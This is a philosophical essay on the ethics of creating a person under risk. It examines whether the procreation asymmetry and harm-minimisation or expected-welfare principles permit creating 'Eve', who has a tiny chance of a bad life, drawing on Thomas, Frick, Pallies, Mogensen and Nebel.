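Rounding tiny chances down to zero cannot explain why we approve of the gamble. We don't ignore a 1 in 10 risk, yet it still seems permissible to create someone with a 90% chance of a great life and a 10% chance of a slightly bad one. Our confidence fades as the bad life becomes more likely. At a 95% chance of the bad life, Eve's expected welfare would still be 4.05, but many people would hesitate to create her. So the intuition may not follow expected welfare exactly, but it is much further from a rule that forbids the gamble whenever the chance of a bad life is above zero.

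The severity of the possible bad life affects our reaction more than its effect on expected welfare would predict. If the bad life has a welfare of −10,000, Eve's expected welfare is only about one point lower than in the original case, but the agent is risking a life of extreme misery, and refusing to create her no longer seems absurd. Benatar has compared having children to Russian roulette with the gun aimed at the child. Because the comparison relies on the bullet being lethal, it would have little force if the gun fired something that only stung.

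Shrinking the good life to 0.01 also makes the prohibition easier to accept. Eve would then most likely have a life barely worth living, and the agent could reasonably ask why she should take even a small risk on Eve's behalf for that. Yet the rule counts equally against both gambles. A defender could reply that good lives give us no reason to create anyone, so how good Eve's life might be should not affect our verdict. That reply is fair against someone who thinks the agent must create Eve, but much less convincing against someone who thinks only that the agent may.

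Because the bad life in the original case is mild, a defender can't appeal to fear of catastrophe. Ordinary caution wouldn't justify the prohibition either. Thomas mentions that a theory might be risk-averse about a person's welfare, which would give possible bad lives extra weight. For the bad life at −1 to outweigh the good one, each unit below zero would have to count more than 999,900 times as much as each unit above it, since 0.9999 × 100 is 999,900 times 0.0001 × 1. Someone that cautious, whose own life was at level zero, would turn down the coin toss for herself.

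## Is it enough that the being's prospects are good?

Most people would accept Eve's coin toss for themselves, but the rule of least expected harm, which assesses her possible lives one at a time, forbids creating her. A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this verdict by applying it *ex ante*, to her prospects as a whole.

### The Expectational Asymmetry

Thomas calls this principle the Expectational Asymmetry. It covers the same choices as the original asymmetry, between creating nobody and creating some additional people.

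- If the additional people would all have bad lives in expectation, the agent ought not to create them.
- If they would all have good lives in expectation, creating them is permissible but not required.

Eve's expected welfare is 99.9899, so the second clause applies, and the agent may either create her or decline to. For lives that are certain to be good or certain to be bad, the principle matches the original asymmetry.

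Thomas recommends the principle mainly because its verdicts are plausible. He thinks it "much more in the right ballpark" than minimising expected harm, though he leaves room for variations. For someone who accepts the complaint rationale, the principle depends on whether the agent can answer the unlucky Eve by saying that her gamble was an excellent one. We accept such replies from surgeons. A patient who suffers a rare complication has no complaint if the operation was a good bet for her. But the patient needed the operation, whereas Eve needed nothing before the agent created her. The *ex ante* defender has to hold that a good enough bet answers the complaint even when nobody needed the bet to be made.

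The principle also covers only choices in which the agent either creates nobody or creates people who are then certain to exist. Many acts only change how likely it is that someone will exist, and a complete rule has to cover those too.

### Two attempts at a rule

McDermott and Meacham each suggested briefly how the harm-minimisation view might handle risk, and Thomas argues that neither suggestion works.

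On McDermott's rule, we still minimise total expected harm, but we measure the harm in each outcome against the person's *expected* welfare under the alternative, rather than her welfare in the same outcome. For someone who would not have existed, these are the same, because nonexistence counts as zero however the coin lands. If the coin lands on its edge, Eve has −1, so the harm is still 1. The expected harm of creating her is still 0.0001, and the agent still ought not to create her.

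The rule, as Thomas describes it, also gives odd results for people who already exist. Suppose that Ben can have either a certain life at level 40 or a coin toss between 100 and 0, which has an expected welfare of 50. If the agent gives Ben the certain 40, he falls short of 50 by 10, however the coin would have landed. If she gives him the toss, he falls short of 40 only on tails, by 40, so the expected harm is 20. The rule therefore requires the certain 40, although the toss has the higher expected welfare.

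On Thomas's reading, Meacham calculates each person's expected welfare before calculating harm. The harm an option does to a person is the largest amount of expected welfare she could have gained under another option. Creating Eve gives her an expected welfare of 99.9899 rather than 0, so it does her no harm. Not creating her does no harm either, if we don't count harms to people who never exist. Both options are therefore permissible. In a choice between creating one person and creating no one, this rule forbids creation exactly when that person's expected welfare is negative, as the Expectational Asymmetry does.

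A problem arises when an option gives someone only a chance of existing. Thomas compares three options, in which the coin again has an extremely small chance of landing on its edge.

| | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Create Eve | 10 | 10 |
| Do not create Eve | 10 | — |
| Take the long shot | 15 | 15 if the coin lands on its edge, otherwise — |

Suppose only the first two options are available. Adam has 10 either way and Eve would have a good life, so by the asymmetry the agent may choose either. To get this result, Meacham's rule has to ignore Eve's loss when she is certain not to exist. If it counted the 10 units she misses, the agent would have to create her, as a total utilitarian would say.

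Now suppose the choice is between creating Eve and taking the long shot. Eve might exist under the long shot, so we can no longer ignore her on the ground that she certainly won't. The long shot gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance of a life at 15, so her expected welfare is 0.0001 × 15 = 0.0015, which is 9.9985 less than the certain life at 10. Adam gains only 5, so the rule forbids the long shot. This is hard to believe, because the agent may choose not to create Eve at all, and the long shot differs from that only in being better for Adam and giving Eve a tiny chance of a life at 15.

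The obvious repair is to ask how well off Eve would be *if she existed*, but this fails when the possible lives are bad. It does make the long shot permissible, since she would have 15 under the long shot and 10 otherwise. But in another of Thomas's cases, one option gives Eve a certain life at −10, and the other gives her a life at −11 if the coin lands on its edge and no life otherwise. Since −10 is better than −11, the repair implies that the agent ought to make sure Eve has a bad life to avoid a tiny chance of a slightly worse one, which cannot be right.

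Another case involves only good lives. One option gives Eve a life at 10 if the coin lands heads and no life otherwise, while the other gives her a life at 9 for certain. Thomas, like Roberts, finds it plausible that the agent may choose either. The table compares the two measures across all three cases.

| | Nonexistence counted as 0 | Welfare if she exists | Plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
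| Certain 10, or tiny chance of 15 (and a gain for Adam) | 10 or 0.0015 | 10 or 15 | The long shot is permissible |
| Certain −10, or tiny chance of −11 | −10 or −0.0011 | −10 or −11 | The long shot is required |
| Certain 9, or 10 on heads only | 9 or 4.9995 | 9 or 10 | Either is permissible |

Counting nonexistence as zero gives acceptable answers for the bad lives but not the good ones. Ignoring the chance of nonexistence gives an acceptable answer only in the first of the three cases. One could use different measures for good and bad lives, but the answer in the last row would still be wrong, because each measure makes one of the options obligatory.

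### Creating Eve on heads or on tails

Another of Thomas's cases raises doubts about judging by prospects at all. The agent tosses a coin and must choose one of two options.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First option | 1 | — |
| Second option | — | 10 |

Eve has an even chance of existing under each option, but her expected welfare is much higher under the second, whether we count nonexistence as zero (5 rather than 0.5) or consider only her welfare if she exists (10 rather than 1). Choosing the first option therefore seems gratuitous.

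Yet if the agent knew that the coin would land heads, she would be choosing between creating Eve at level 1 and creating nobody, and the asymmetry permits either. If she knew that it would land tails, she would be choosing between creating nobody and creating Eve at level 10, and again she could do either. The first option would be permissible whatever she learned about the coin, so it is hard to see how not knowing could make it wrong.

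Thomas is unsure what to say here. He raises the possibility that the second option is better, because it has the higher expected total welfare, but that the agent doesn't have to choose it. Someone who judges strictly by prospects must instead hold that the agent's ignorance creates an obligation.

A defender of the Expectational Asymmetry could give prospects a smaller role, using them only when the verdicts for the possible outcomes conflict. In the risky creation case, the agent could permissibly create Eve if she knew that the coin would land heads, but not if she knew that it would land on its edge. She needs some way to combine these verdicts, and Eve's expected welfare provides one. In the heads-or-tails case the verdicts agree, so there is nothing to combine. This position is consistent, but it is no longer the simple thought that we should judge a creation by the being's prospects.

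### Does Eve have prospects before she exists?

A more basic worry is that Eve does not exist before the agent acts, so it may seem that nobody has any prospects for the agent to judge. In his doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics*, Thomas (2016) borrows Gregory Kavka's picture of someone who chooses on behalf of a client who might or might not exist. Thomas thinks this is about right, since we already make choices for the sake of possible descendants. Eve's prospects are conditional. They describe how her life might go *if* the agent creates her, and the agent can assess that without supposing that she already exists in some form.

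In the risky creation case, the same person exists however the coin lands, so it is easy to say what her prospects were. Suppose instead that the toss decides which of two frozen embryos the agent implants. Heads or tails leads to a child with a life at 100, and the edge leads to a different child with a life at −1. "The child whom the agent creates" still has a 99.99% chance of a great life, but no particular child has that chance, because one would have a great life if she existed and the other would have a bad one. The agent can't tell the unlucky child that she had excellent prospects, because she never had any chance of a life at 100. Some risks in real reproduction depend on which sperm meets which egg, so they are more like the two embryos than Eve's coin.

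A harder question, which Thomas calls the Risky Existential Question, is how good a prospect is for someone when it includes a chance that she never exists. He tests possible answers on two examples. In the first, a woman in early pregnancy can take a vitamin that would improve the life of her child, Jill, from mediocre (say, 1) to very good (10), but would lower the chance that Jill is born from 95.01% to 95%. In the second, an agent can incubate a frozen embryo, which would guarantee Jill a life at 10, or toss a coin to decide whether to incubate it.

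Comparativists hold that existing can be better or worse for a person than not existing, so they assign nonexistence a value. If that value is zero, the expected value for Jill is 9.5 if the woman takes the vitamin and 0.9501 if she doesn't, which explains why she should take it for Jill's sake. The second example is harder for comparativists. Their view implies that a certain life at 6 would be better for Jill than the coin toss, which has an expected value of 5. Thomas has the opposite intuition, since Jill would have 10 if she existed at all.

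Strong non-comparativists hold that we can't compare a prospect in which Jill is certain to exist with one in which she might not. Thomas thinks the natural extension is that any difference in her chance of existing makes two prospects incomparable. A difference of 1 in 10,000 in the chance of a birth would then be enough to leave the woman with no reason based on Jill's good to take the vitamin.

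Conditionalists judge a prospect by how good it is for Jill if she exists. They recommend the vitamin and consider the toss exactly as good for her as certain incubation. In his thesis, Thomas finds this answer the most intuitively satisfying. But combined with other principles he defends there, it leads to a form of average utilitarianism, which he thinks is unacceptable. The later case of −10 and −11 is a further reason not to choose this way.

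These disagreements matter less for the risky creation case than for acts that change the chance of existence. If the agent creates Eve, she exists in every outcome, so the three views have no chance of nonexistence to disagree about. They disagree about how her prospects compare with never existing. Comparativists hold that being created is better for her by 99.9899 units. Strong non-comparativists hold that the two are incomparable. Conditionalists cannot assess certain nonexistence, because she exists in no outcome. None of these views implies that the gamble is worse for Eve than never existing, so none supports the charge that her prospects are bad for her. But comparativists who accept the asymmetry have to explain why the agent may withhold something that would be so much better for Eve.

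### What Eve can be expected to approve

Another way to judge a creation in advance is to ask what the person created will think of it. In *Pessimism and Procreation*, Pallies supposes for the sake of argument that life is bad for us, so we would all be better off never having existed. He argues that having children would often still be permissible, because the children will approve of having come into existence.

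Pallies's main example involves a meteor shower. You could wake your father, who is ill and needs his rest, to watch it with you. If you do, he will be worse off overall, because he will feel worse and will sleep through a sunrise that would have been just as beautiful. But you know him well enough to know that he will be glad you woke him. Pallies thinks that waking him may well be permissible. Your father's approval *defeats* your reason to let him sleep, meaning that it weakens that reason, but it need not provide a reason to wake him.

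Pallies describes several ways approval can fail to have this effect. You may have no good grounds for expecting it. The harm may be so great that even a weakened reason against the act is decisive. The approval may rest on ignorance of the harm, or be inappropriate, as it would be if your father approved because he hated himself and welcomed his own suffering.

Pallies argues that we can properly approve of something that is worse for us. He imagines that the hospital nearly switched you with another baby, and that in the life you missed, your friends would have been a little kinder and your achievements greater. He thinks few people would wish for the switch, because they care about the friends and projects they actually have. This preference is biased, but the bias doesn't make it a mistake, since approval, unlike belief, does not aim at truth. For the same reason, someone might be glad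 to exist even if existing was somewhat worse for her. As evidence that future people will approve of having been born, Pallies cites surveys of 1.3 million people in 51 countries, most of whom were at least moderately satisfied with their lives. He acknowledges that satisfaction with life is only indirect evidence of this approval.

In Eve's case, this reply has an advantage over the appeal to expected welfare. The agent can be almost certain that Eve will have a great life and be glad of it. Even if the coin lands on its edge, her life will be only slightly worse than none, and she may well be attached to the people and projects in it. She might then approve of having been created although her life was bad for her. If so, the agent can offer her a justification after the coin lands as well as before.

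Approval only weakens a reason against creating someone, so it can make creation permissible without making it obligatory. This fits the half of the asymmetry about good lives. Pallies contrasts his view with Elizabeth Harman's, which treats the fact that you will be glad you did something as a defeasible reason to think you should do it. If Eve's gladness worked that way, the agent might come under pressure to create her. Pallies also distinguishes his view from appeals to hypothetical consent, since the agent predicts that Eve will approve and doesn't claim that she ought to.

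This view weakens the other half of the asymmetry, the claim that it is wrong to create bad lives. If approval can excuse a small chance of a life at −1, it can also excuse a certainty of one. An agent who knew that Eve's life would be mildly bad, and that she would be glad of it anyway, could permissibly create her. Pallies accepts that his view conflicts with the usual statement of the asymmetry, which he thinks confuses lives that are bad for people with lives that are terrible. But someone who adopted his view only to defend the asymmetry against the risky-creation objection would give up part of the asymmetry. The view also does not help with beings that could never form an attitude towards their own existence.

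### A nearly even gamble

The Expectational Asymmetry permits some gambles that look reckless. Suppose that Eve, if created, would have a 51% chance of a life at 100 and a 49% chance of a life at −100. Her expected welfare is

0.51 × 100 + 0.49 × (−100) = 51 − 49 = 2,

so the agent may create her. The principle treats this gamble exactly like a certain life at level 2, although there is nearly an even chance that Eve will have a life as bad as the great life is good.

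A larger reward makes even worse odds acceptable. If the chance of the life at −100 were 99%, the agent could still create Eve if the good life were above 9,900, because 0.01 × 9,900 = 99 = 0.99 × 100. For any risk short of certainty, some reward is large enough to make the gamble permissible, whereas the rule of least expected harm forbids it whatever the reward. Someone who rejects that rule because it ignores how good Eve's life might be may still feel that expected welfare gives her possible good life too much weight.

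Part of the discomfort may come from how we read the numbers. One way to assign welfare levels is by gambles, and Thomas's thesis discusses the assumption that welfare can be represented numerically so that one prospect is better for a person than another just when its expected welfare is higher. On such a scale, a life at −100 is by definition one that an equal chance of a life at 100 exactly balances. If you picture years of torment and feel sure that no 51% chance of happiness could make up for a 49% chance of them, you are picturing a life far below −100 on this scale, and the gamble in the example involves something milder.

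This answers the objection that the gamble is bad *for Eve*. It is less effective against the objection that the agent had no need to take it. In the original case, the agent could tell Eve that almost any sensible person would have taken the bet. Here Eve has a miserable life and would have missed nothing if she had not been created, and the agent could tell her only that the odds were slightly in her favour. Expected approval gives a more cautious verdict, because a 51% chance that Eve will be glad is not good grounds for believing that she will be. On Pallies's view, her approval would therefore not excuse the agent.

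### Would more caution help?

A defender could build the risk aversion that Thomas allows for into the principle. To see what this would do, we can borrow a simple form of risk aversion from the philosopher Lara Buchak, whose work his thesis discusses. We start from the worst outcome and add the gain from getting the better one instead, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. If the weight is the probability itself, the result is expected welfare. If the weight is smaller, the chance of something better counts for less. Suppose that we use the square of the probability. The original gamble then has a value of

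−1 + 0.9999² × 101 = 99.98,

which is almost the same as its expected welfare. The near-even gamble has a value of

−100 + 0.51² × 200 = −47.98,

so a cautious version of the Expectational Asymmetry would forbid it. The table adds three variations from the discussion of the original case, with a good life at 100 throughout.

| Chance and level of the bad life | Expected welfare | Cautious value |
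|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 chance of −1 | 99.99 | 99.98 |
| 10% chance of −1 | 89.9 | 80.81 |
| 95% chance of −1 | 4.05 | −0.75 |
| 1 in 10,000 chance of −10,000 | 98.99 | 97.98 |
| 49% chance of −100 | 2 | −47.98 |

This fits common reactions fairly well when the chance of the bad life varies. It permits creating Eve at a 10% risk of a slightly bad life and forbids it at 95%, where many people would hesitate. But it gives very little weight to a tiny risk of extreme misery. To forbid that gamble, we would need far more caution, such as using the hundredth power of the probability instead of the square. That much caution would also forbid creating anyone with more than about a 0.7% chance of a life as bad as the good one would be good, which might rule out many ordinary births.

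The limiting case is a rule that Thomas calls Pessimism, on which a prospect is only as good as its worst possible outcome. Eve's gamble would then be worth −1, and the agent ought not to create her. Thomas rejects the rule as "clearly too extreme" because it lets even a slight risk of a slight loss cancel out a very probable and very large gain, which is exactly what happens in Eve's case. A rule could easily fall between Pessimism and expected welfare, permitting her coin toss and forbidding the near-even one.

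Any such rule is hard to justify. Thomas's thesis contains an argument against being more cautious on a person's behalf than her own good warrants. Suppose a choice affects only Ann, who can have either an even chance of welfare 2 or 0, or welfare 1 for certain. If expected welfare measures how good a prospect is for her, the two options are equally good for Ann. Someone who prefers the certain 1 should still prefer it when it is reduced by a tiny amount, and would then be choosing what is worse for Ann when nobody else is affected. The same objection applies to an agent who refuses the near-even gamble on Eve's behalf and gives her a certain life at 1 instead. The agent can answer it by denying that expected welfare measures how good a prospect is for Eve. In that case, the caution belongs in the account of Eve's good and should guide choices for existing people as well.

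It also remains unclear how cautious the agent should be. A doctor can ask an existing patient how much risk she is willing to take, and sensible patients give different answers. Thomas suggests that what is good for people may leave room for such differences. Eve can't be asked, and any attitude to risk she later has will come too late to guide the agent. The agent could refuse every gamble that at least one reasonable attitude to risk rules out, or allow every gamble that at least one permits. The near-even gamble fails the first test and may pass the second, while Eve's original coin toss passes both.

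## Can a great life offset the risk without being a reason to create?

An agent who goes by Eve's prospects is permitted but not required to create her. For this to make sense, Eve's almost certain great life must offset the tiny chance of a bad one without counting at all toward an obligation to create her. This kind of offsetting can look like a trick, because whatever weighs against a reason not to do something would seem to be a reason to do it.

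### Requiring and justifying

The philosopher Joshua Gert distinguishes two kinds of strength that a reason can have. Requiring strength can make it wrong not to act, and justifying strength can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Gert drew the distinction for rational choice, but it works for morality too. Suppose that your children depend on you and a stranger is trapped in a burning house. It would be wrong to run in for the thrill of it, but permissible to run in to save the stranger. It is also permissible to stay outside, so the stranger's life justifies the risk without requiring you to take it.

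Suppose that Eve's possible bad life has requiring strength, that her possible good life has only justifying strength, and that we measure each strength by multiplying the welfare level by its probability. The case against creating her has a strength of 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001. The great life can justify acting against requiring reasons with a strength of up to 0.9999 × 100 = 99.99, so creating her is permissible. It is not obligatory, because nothing in favour of it has requiring strength. Creating Eve would be wrong if she were certain to have a bad life, since there would be no good life to justify it, and optional if she were certain to have a good one.

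Possible good need not offset possible bad one for one. If each unit of possible good could offset only half a unit of possible bad, creating Eve would still be permissible, since the expected good after halving, 49.995, far exceeds the expected bad, 0.0001. The near-even gamble would be wrong, since its expected good after halving, 0.51 × 100 × 0.5 = 25.5, is less than its expected bad, 49. So a defender could apply this caution to decisions about creating people without applying it to judgments about what is good for them.

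But the burning house example shows only that some reasons can justify an act without requiring it. You may stay outside because going in is dangerous for you. If you could save the stranger by pressing a button, you would have to press it. Creating Eve places no burden on the agent, yet the agent still doesn't have to create her. Something other than the burden on the agent must therefore explain why the happiness of a possible person lacks requiring strength.

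### McMahan's question

McMahan drew a parallel distinction for the good things in a life. They have a *reason-giving* function if they count as reasons to bring the life about, and a *cancelling* function if they weigh against the bad things in it. For people who exist anyway, good things do both. For example, the benefits of a medical treatment make up for its side effects and are also the reason to have it.

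McMahan argued that the asymmetry requires the good things in a life to offset the bad ones even if they give no reason to create that life. Every life contains some bad things. If nothing in the life could offset them, there would be a standing reason not to have any child, and parents could answer it only by pointing to benefits for other people. Having children would be an "essentially selfish activity". But the asymmetry implies that there is no general reason against creating people whose lives would be worth living. McMahan then asked why good things should still offset bad ones but no longer give reasons when the choice is whether to create someone, and said that he did not know.

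His question is about good and bad things within the same life. In the coin toss, the great life and the bad life are alternative outcomes, so even someone who accepts that good things can cancel bad ones within a life needs a separate argument for cancelling across the two lives.

### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick tries to answer McMahan by explaining where our reasons to make people happy come from. He thinks that well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round. A person matters because of properties such as being able to fare well or badly and to choose her own ends. Nobody has these properties in a world where she does not exist. So our reasons to benefit someone depend on her existing, and if we never create a happy person, there is nobody whose missing happiness we have reason to care about.

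To explain why we must not create miserable people, Frick introduces what he calls normative standards. In one of his examples, a climber on Mount Everest needs a working oxygen mask, while someone who stays in the lowlands does not. Lacking a mask is a reason not to climb, but having one is no reason to climb. Similarly, knowing that you would break a promise is a reason not to make it, but knowing that you would keep it is no reason to make it. Creating a person also brings in a standard, that her life should be at least worth living.

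He takes the resulting reason to be a reason to make a whole conditional true, that if I create someone, she has a life worth living. If the reason arose only once I had created someone, I would have no reason beforehand to avoid creating a person whose life was bound to be miserable. Because the reason covers the whole conditional, I can comply by not creating anyone, and this is the only way to comply when the child could not have a life worth living.

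Frick can now reply to McMahan with an analogy. Suppose a tennis professional has agreed to play an amateur. He would be ashamed to lose the match but would get no credit for winning it. He is bound to lose some points, but that is no reason to refuse to play, because only losing the match is shameful, and the points he wins help him avoid that. Similarly, the good things in a life help it meet the standard of being worth living, although meeting that standard is no reason to create the life. Frick's account of the asymmetry therefore implies, without an extra assumption, that good things can cancel bad things within a life.

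Frick's tennis example supports the objection once we add risk. Suppose the professional has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the match. Losing would be bad and winning would be worth nothing, so the chance of losing is a small reason not to play, and nothing offsets it. An oxygen mask with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing is likewise a small reason to stay at home. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a reason to ensure that if *p*, then *q* is equivalent to a reason to avoid *p* without *q*. Frick might therefore as well say that breaking promises is bad and keeping them is neutral. The risky-creation objection is about this kind of gamble, between something bad and something neutral.

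Frick recognises that the asymmetry makes such objections harder to answer. His first reply is that parents have their own reasons to want children, but the risky creation case excludes those reasons. His other reply does apply to Eve. He holds that a good life *benefits* the person who comes to have it, though the benefit is no reason to create her. He thinks the likely benefit can still help justify the risk. If her chance of a bad life was low enough and the good life she was likely to have was good enough, then on his view her parents can afterwards justify to her the risk they took, even if she was unlucky.

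Someone may object that a benefit can outweigh a harm for a person without making it right to impose the harm on her. Frick discusses an example from Seana Shiffrin in which a rich man drops gold cubes, each worth $5 million, on an island whose people he cannot consult. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall, yet the drop still seems wrong. Shiffrin contrasts it with breaking an unconscious driver's arm to pull her from a car about to explode, and thinks the difference is that the rescuer prevents a greater harm. Frick thinks the difference is that the islanders, unlike the driver, were able to decide for themselves. He tests this with a surgeon who amputates a distant patient's hand by remote control, without asking, to save the patient's leg. The surgeon prevents a greater harm but still seems to act wrongly. Since nobody can consent to her own creation, creating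 a person overrides no decision of hers. This removes one objection to creating Eve, though the unconscious driver was already in danger and Eve was not.

Frick's justification also depends on the unlucky person having had a chance of a good life. But if one of two embryos would have a good life and the other a bad one, a child from the second never had that chance. Frick calls this the "New Problem of Non-Identity". He answers it by discounting the child's complaint by the small probability that the child would exist and suffer, and weighing it against the burden that a ban on procreation would be certain to place on would-be parents.

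In a risky creation case, a ban burdens nobody. By Frick's reasoning, the agent may therefore toss a coin to decide how Eve's life goes, but not to decide which of two embryos to implant when one would have a bad life. This distinction is awkward if the chances and the lives are the same in both cases.

### A neutral thing that cancels a bad one

So far offsetting has been a claim about reasons, but it can also be a claim about the value of outcomes. There is an argument that anyone who accepts the asymmetry is committed to something like this second claim.

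In its value version, the asymmetry implies that adding a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse. John Broome calls this the intuition of neutrality and examines it in *Should We Value Population?* (Broome 2005). *Do not go gentle* (Mogensen 2021) uses small examples to work out what neutrality means. Suppose that one person exists at level 5, and we could add a second person at level 5 or at level 6. If "neutral" meant "exactly as good", both additions would leave the outcome as good as before, so the two larger outcomes would be equally good. But the outcome with the second person at level 6 is better, because that person is better off and nobody is worse off. Neutrality must therefore mean that the outcomes with and without the added person are incommensurate.

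This has a surprising consequence, which the next table shows. The numbers in each cell are the welfare levels of different people.

| | Nobody added | Modest lives added | The outcome to assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing person loses | 5, — | 5, 1 | 4, 4 |
| A bad life comes with a good one | 5, —, — | 5, 1, 1 | 5, −1, 5 |

In the row where an existing person loses, neutrality implies that adding someone at level 1 does not make things worse. Going from (5, 1) to (4, 4) is plausibly an improvement, since the same two people have more welfare in total and share it equally. So (4, 4) is not worse than adding nobody. If it were, adding nobody would also be better than (5, 1), which contradicts neutrality. Yet (4, 4) differs from adding nobody only in that the first person loses a unit, which is bad, and an extra person has a good life, which is neutral, so the neutral change has cancelled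 the bad one.

Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it is "able to swallow up bad things and neutralize them". Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, uses the name Decomposition Principle for the natural assumption that if one change is bad and another is neutral, the two together are bad. Broome thinks the principle is true and concludes that neutrality is false. Mogensen points out that someone who accepts the asymmetry already accepts neutrality, so she has strong grounds for rejecting the principle, and critics can't assume it when they work out what her view implies. He uses this to answer Holtug's argument that the asymmetry favours human extinction, and illustrates it with the table's other row. By the same steps, adding a life at −1 together with a life at 5 is not worse than adding nobody.

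Mogensen also applies the argument to Benatar, using pairs of numbers for the welfare of one possible person, Davina, in two periods of her life. She could have a life with no suffering, (1, 1), or one with a blissful period and a mildly bad one, (5, −1). Benatar accepts that a life without any suffering is no worse for someone than never existing. The second life seems better for Davina than the first, because gaining four units in one period more than makes up for losing two in the other. So the second life can't be worse for her than never existing, and Benatar was wrong to infer that any suffering would make it worse. He may be right that the suffering counts against the life and that the happiness gives it no advantage over never existing, but his conclusion follows only if a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad.

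Benatar could refuse to rank (5, −1) above (1, 1). But he would then have to say that a little suffering outweighs any amount of happiness even when comparing two lives a person might lead, and few people choose careers or cities that way.

### From added lives to uncertain ones

Mogensen's examples contain no risk, so the next step, which applies the same reasoning to Eve's coin, is not his. It compares three options.

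| | Heads or tails (0.9999) | Edge (0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| Do not create Eve | — | — |
| Create Eve with a sure life at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Create Eve with the gamble | 100 | −1 |

A sure life at 1 is not worse than nonexistence, and the gamble is better for Eve than a sure life at 1. If the gamble were worse than nonexistence, the sure life would be too, because it is worse than the gamble. So the gamble is not worse than nonexistence.

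The argument relies on these assumptions:

- *Neutrality.* A life that is certain to be good, even slightly, is not worse than no life. The value version of the asymmetry includes this.
- *The ranking of prospects.* The gamble is better for Eve than the sure life at 1. Expected welfare puts them at 99.9899 and 1, and the cautious measure from the previous section, which squares the probability of the better outcome, puts them at 99.98 and 1. Only something close to Thomas's Pessimism, which values a prospect by its worst outcome, would reverse the ranking.
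- *Transitivity.* If one option is better than another, and that one is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- *From value to permission.* If creating Eve is not worse than not creating her, it is not wrong, given that the only objection to creating her is what might happen to her.

The same reasoning shows that the gamble is also not better than nonexistence, or exactly as good. If it were either, a sure life at 200, which is better for Eve than the gamble, would be better than nonexistence, and the asymmetry denies that any good life is. So the gamble and nonexistence are incommensurate. Eve's likely great life cancels the value-based case against creating her, but it doesn't make creating her better than not creating her.

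Cancelling has a limit, because the same argument can also show that a gamble is worse than nonexistence. Suppose that Eve had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a life at 100 and would otherwise have a life at −1. Her expected welfare would be 0.01 − 0.9999 = −0.9899. By that measure the gamble would be worse for her than a sure life at −0.5, and therefore worse than nonexistence. If expected welfare is the right way to rank prospects, every gamble with a positive expected welfare is better than some sure good life, and every gamble with a negative one is worse than some sure bad life. The dividing line is then zero expected welfare, exactly where the Expectational Asymmetry puts it.

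### How the harm-minimisation view escapes

The harm-minimisation view is a theory of what we ought to choose, but we can compare it with this argument by applying it to each pair of options. If the options are not creating Eve and creating her with a sure life at 1, neither involves any harm, so the agent may choose either. If the options are the sure life and the gamble, the sure life has an expected harm of 0.9999 × 99 = 98.9901, because Eve would probably have been 99 units better off with the gamble. The gamble has an expected harm of 0.0001 × 2 = 0.0002, so the agent ought to choose it. If the options are the gamble and not creating Eve, the agent ought not to create her.

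On this view, not creating Eve is better than the gamble, and the gamble is better than the sure life, but not creating Eve is not better than the sure life. One can then accept neutrality and the ranking of prospects, and avoid the conclusion by denying transitivity.

This view has a problem. Suppose the agent has permissibly and irrevocably arranged to create Eve with a sure life at 1, and someone unexpectedly offers to replace that life with the gamble. The agent must accept, because Eve will exist anyway and the gamble is far better for her. The agent has now created Eve with the gamble by taking a permissible step and then an obligatory one. Yet if the gamble had been the only way to create Eve from the start, creating her would have been wrong.

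A defender might reply that what we may choose often depends on what else is available, so we shouldn't expect verdicts about different pairs of options to be consistent with each other. This has some merit, since a person's complaint does depend on what else the agent could have done for her. Frick himself rejects one version of the principle that adding an option should not change how the others compare. But the gamble gives Eve the same small chance of a bad life whether the alternative is a sure life or no life. Since the barely good life was no worse than never living, it is odd for a small risk to be well worth taking for someone who would otherwise have that life but wrong to take for someone who would otherwise never live.

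The half-rate version of justifying reasons has the same difficulty. It forbids the near-even gamble, whose expected welfare is 2, while permitting a sure life with welfare 1. If the gamble is better for Eve than the sure life, the verdicts are intransitive again. Someone who wants to forbid the gamble and keep transitivity must deny that the gamble is better for her than the sure life.

### Nebel's conditional goods

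Nebel's explanation of why a good life would be incommensurate with nonexistence starts from conditional desires. I do not want to die next week, but if I do, I want my children to have my house. This desire is satisfied if I die and they get the house, frustrated if I die and they don't, and cancelled if I live. I have to prefer that it be cancelled rather than frustrated, but I do not have to prefer that it be satisfied rather than cancelled, since that would mean preferring to die.

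Nebel's conditional goods work in the same way. According to his conditional-on-existence claim, everything good for us is good only on a condition that entails that we exist. Pleasure, for example, may be good only for beings that are or have been conscious, which would explain why we don't regret, for a rock's sake, that it feels none. If Eve never exists, her goods are cancelled, which is better for her than having them frustrated but neither better nor worse than having them satisfied. A bad life can then be worse for a person than nonexistence, although a good life is not better.

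Nebel also designed the account to explain judgements about death. Suppose an asteroid is about to kill Ziggy, a newly conceived human being, and Addie, who is twenty. If both would otherwise have had happy lives until eighty, many people think death is worse for Addie, although Ziggy loses twenty more years. If both would have had miserable lives, death seems better for Ziggy, because it spares him more misery. Nebel explains the difference by arguing that most of the goods in a human life are conditional on attitudes or capacities that Ziggy does not yet have. Ziggy's death cancels those goods, while Addie's death frustrates some of hers. Nebel admits that this argument has little force for someone who doesn't share the judgement about Ziggy.

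The antinatalist objection to this account assumes that an option is worse overall if it is pseudodominated, meaning that it is worse in some respect and better in none. Nebel shows that this assumption cannot be right in general. The following numerical example applies the structure of his argument to a fair spinner with three colours.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 11 | — |
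| Option B | 11 | — | 10 |
| Option C | — | 10 | 11 |

If the spinner lands on red, B is better for Eve than A. On green and blue, she exists under only one of the two options, and both of her possible lives are good, so the outcomes are incommensurate. B is therefore better than A in one respect and worse in none. In the same way, C is better than B because of blue, and A is better than C because of green. If being worse in this way made an option wrong, all three would be wrong. Yet all three give Eve the same prospects: a one in three chance each of a life at 10, a life at 11 and no life.

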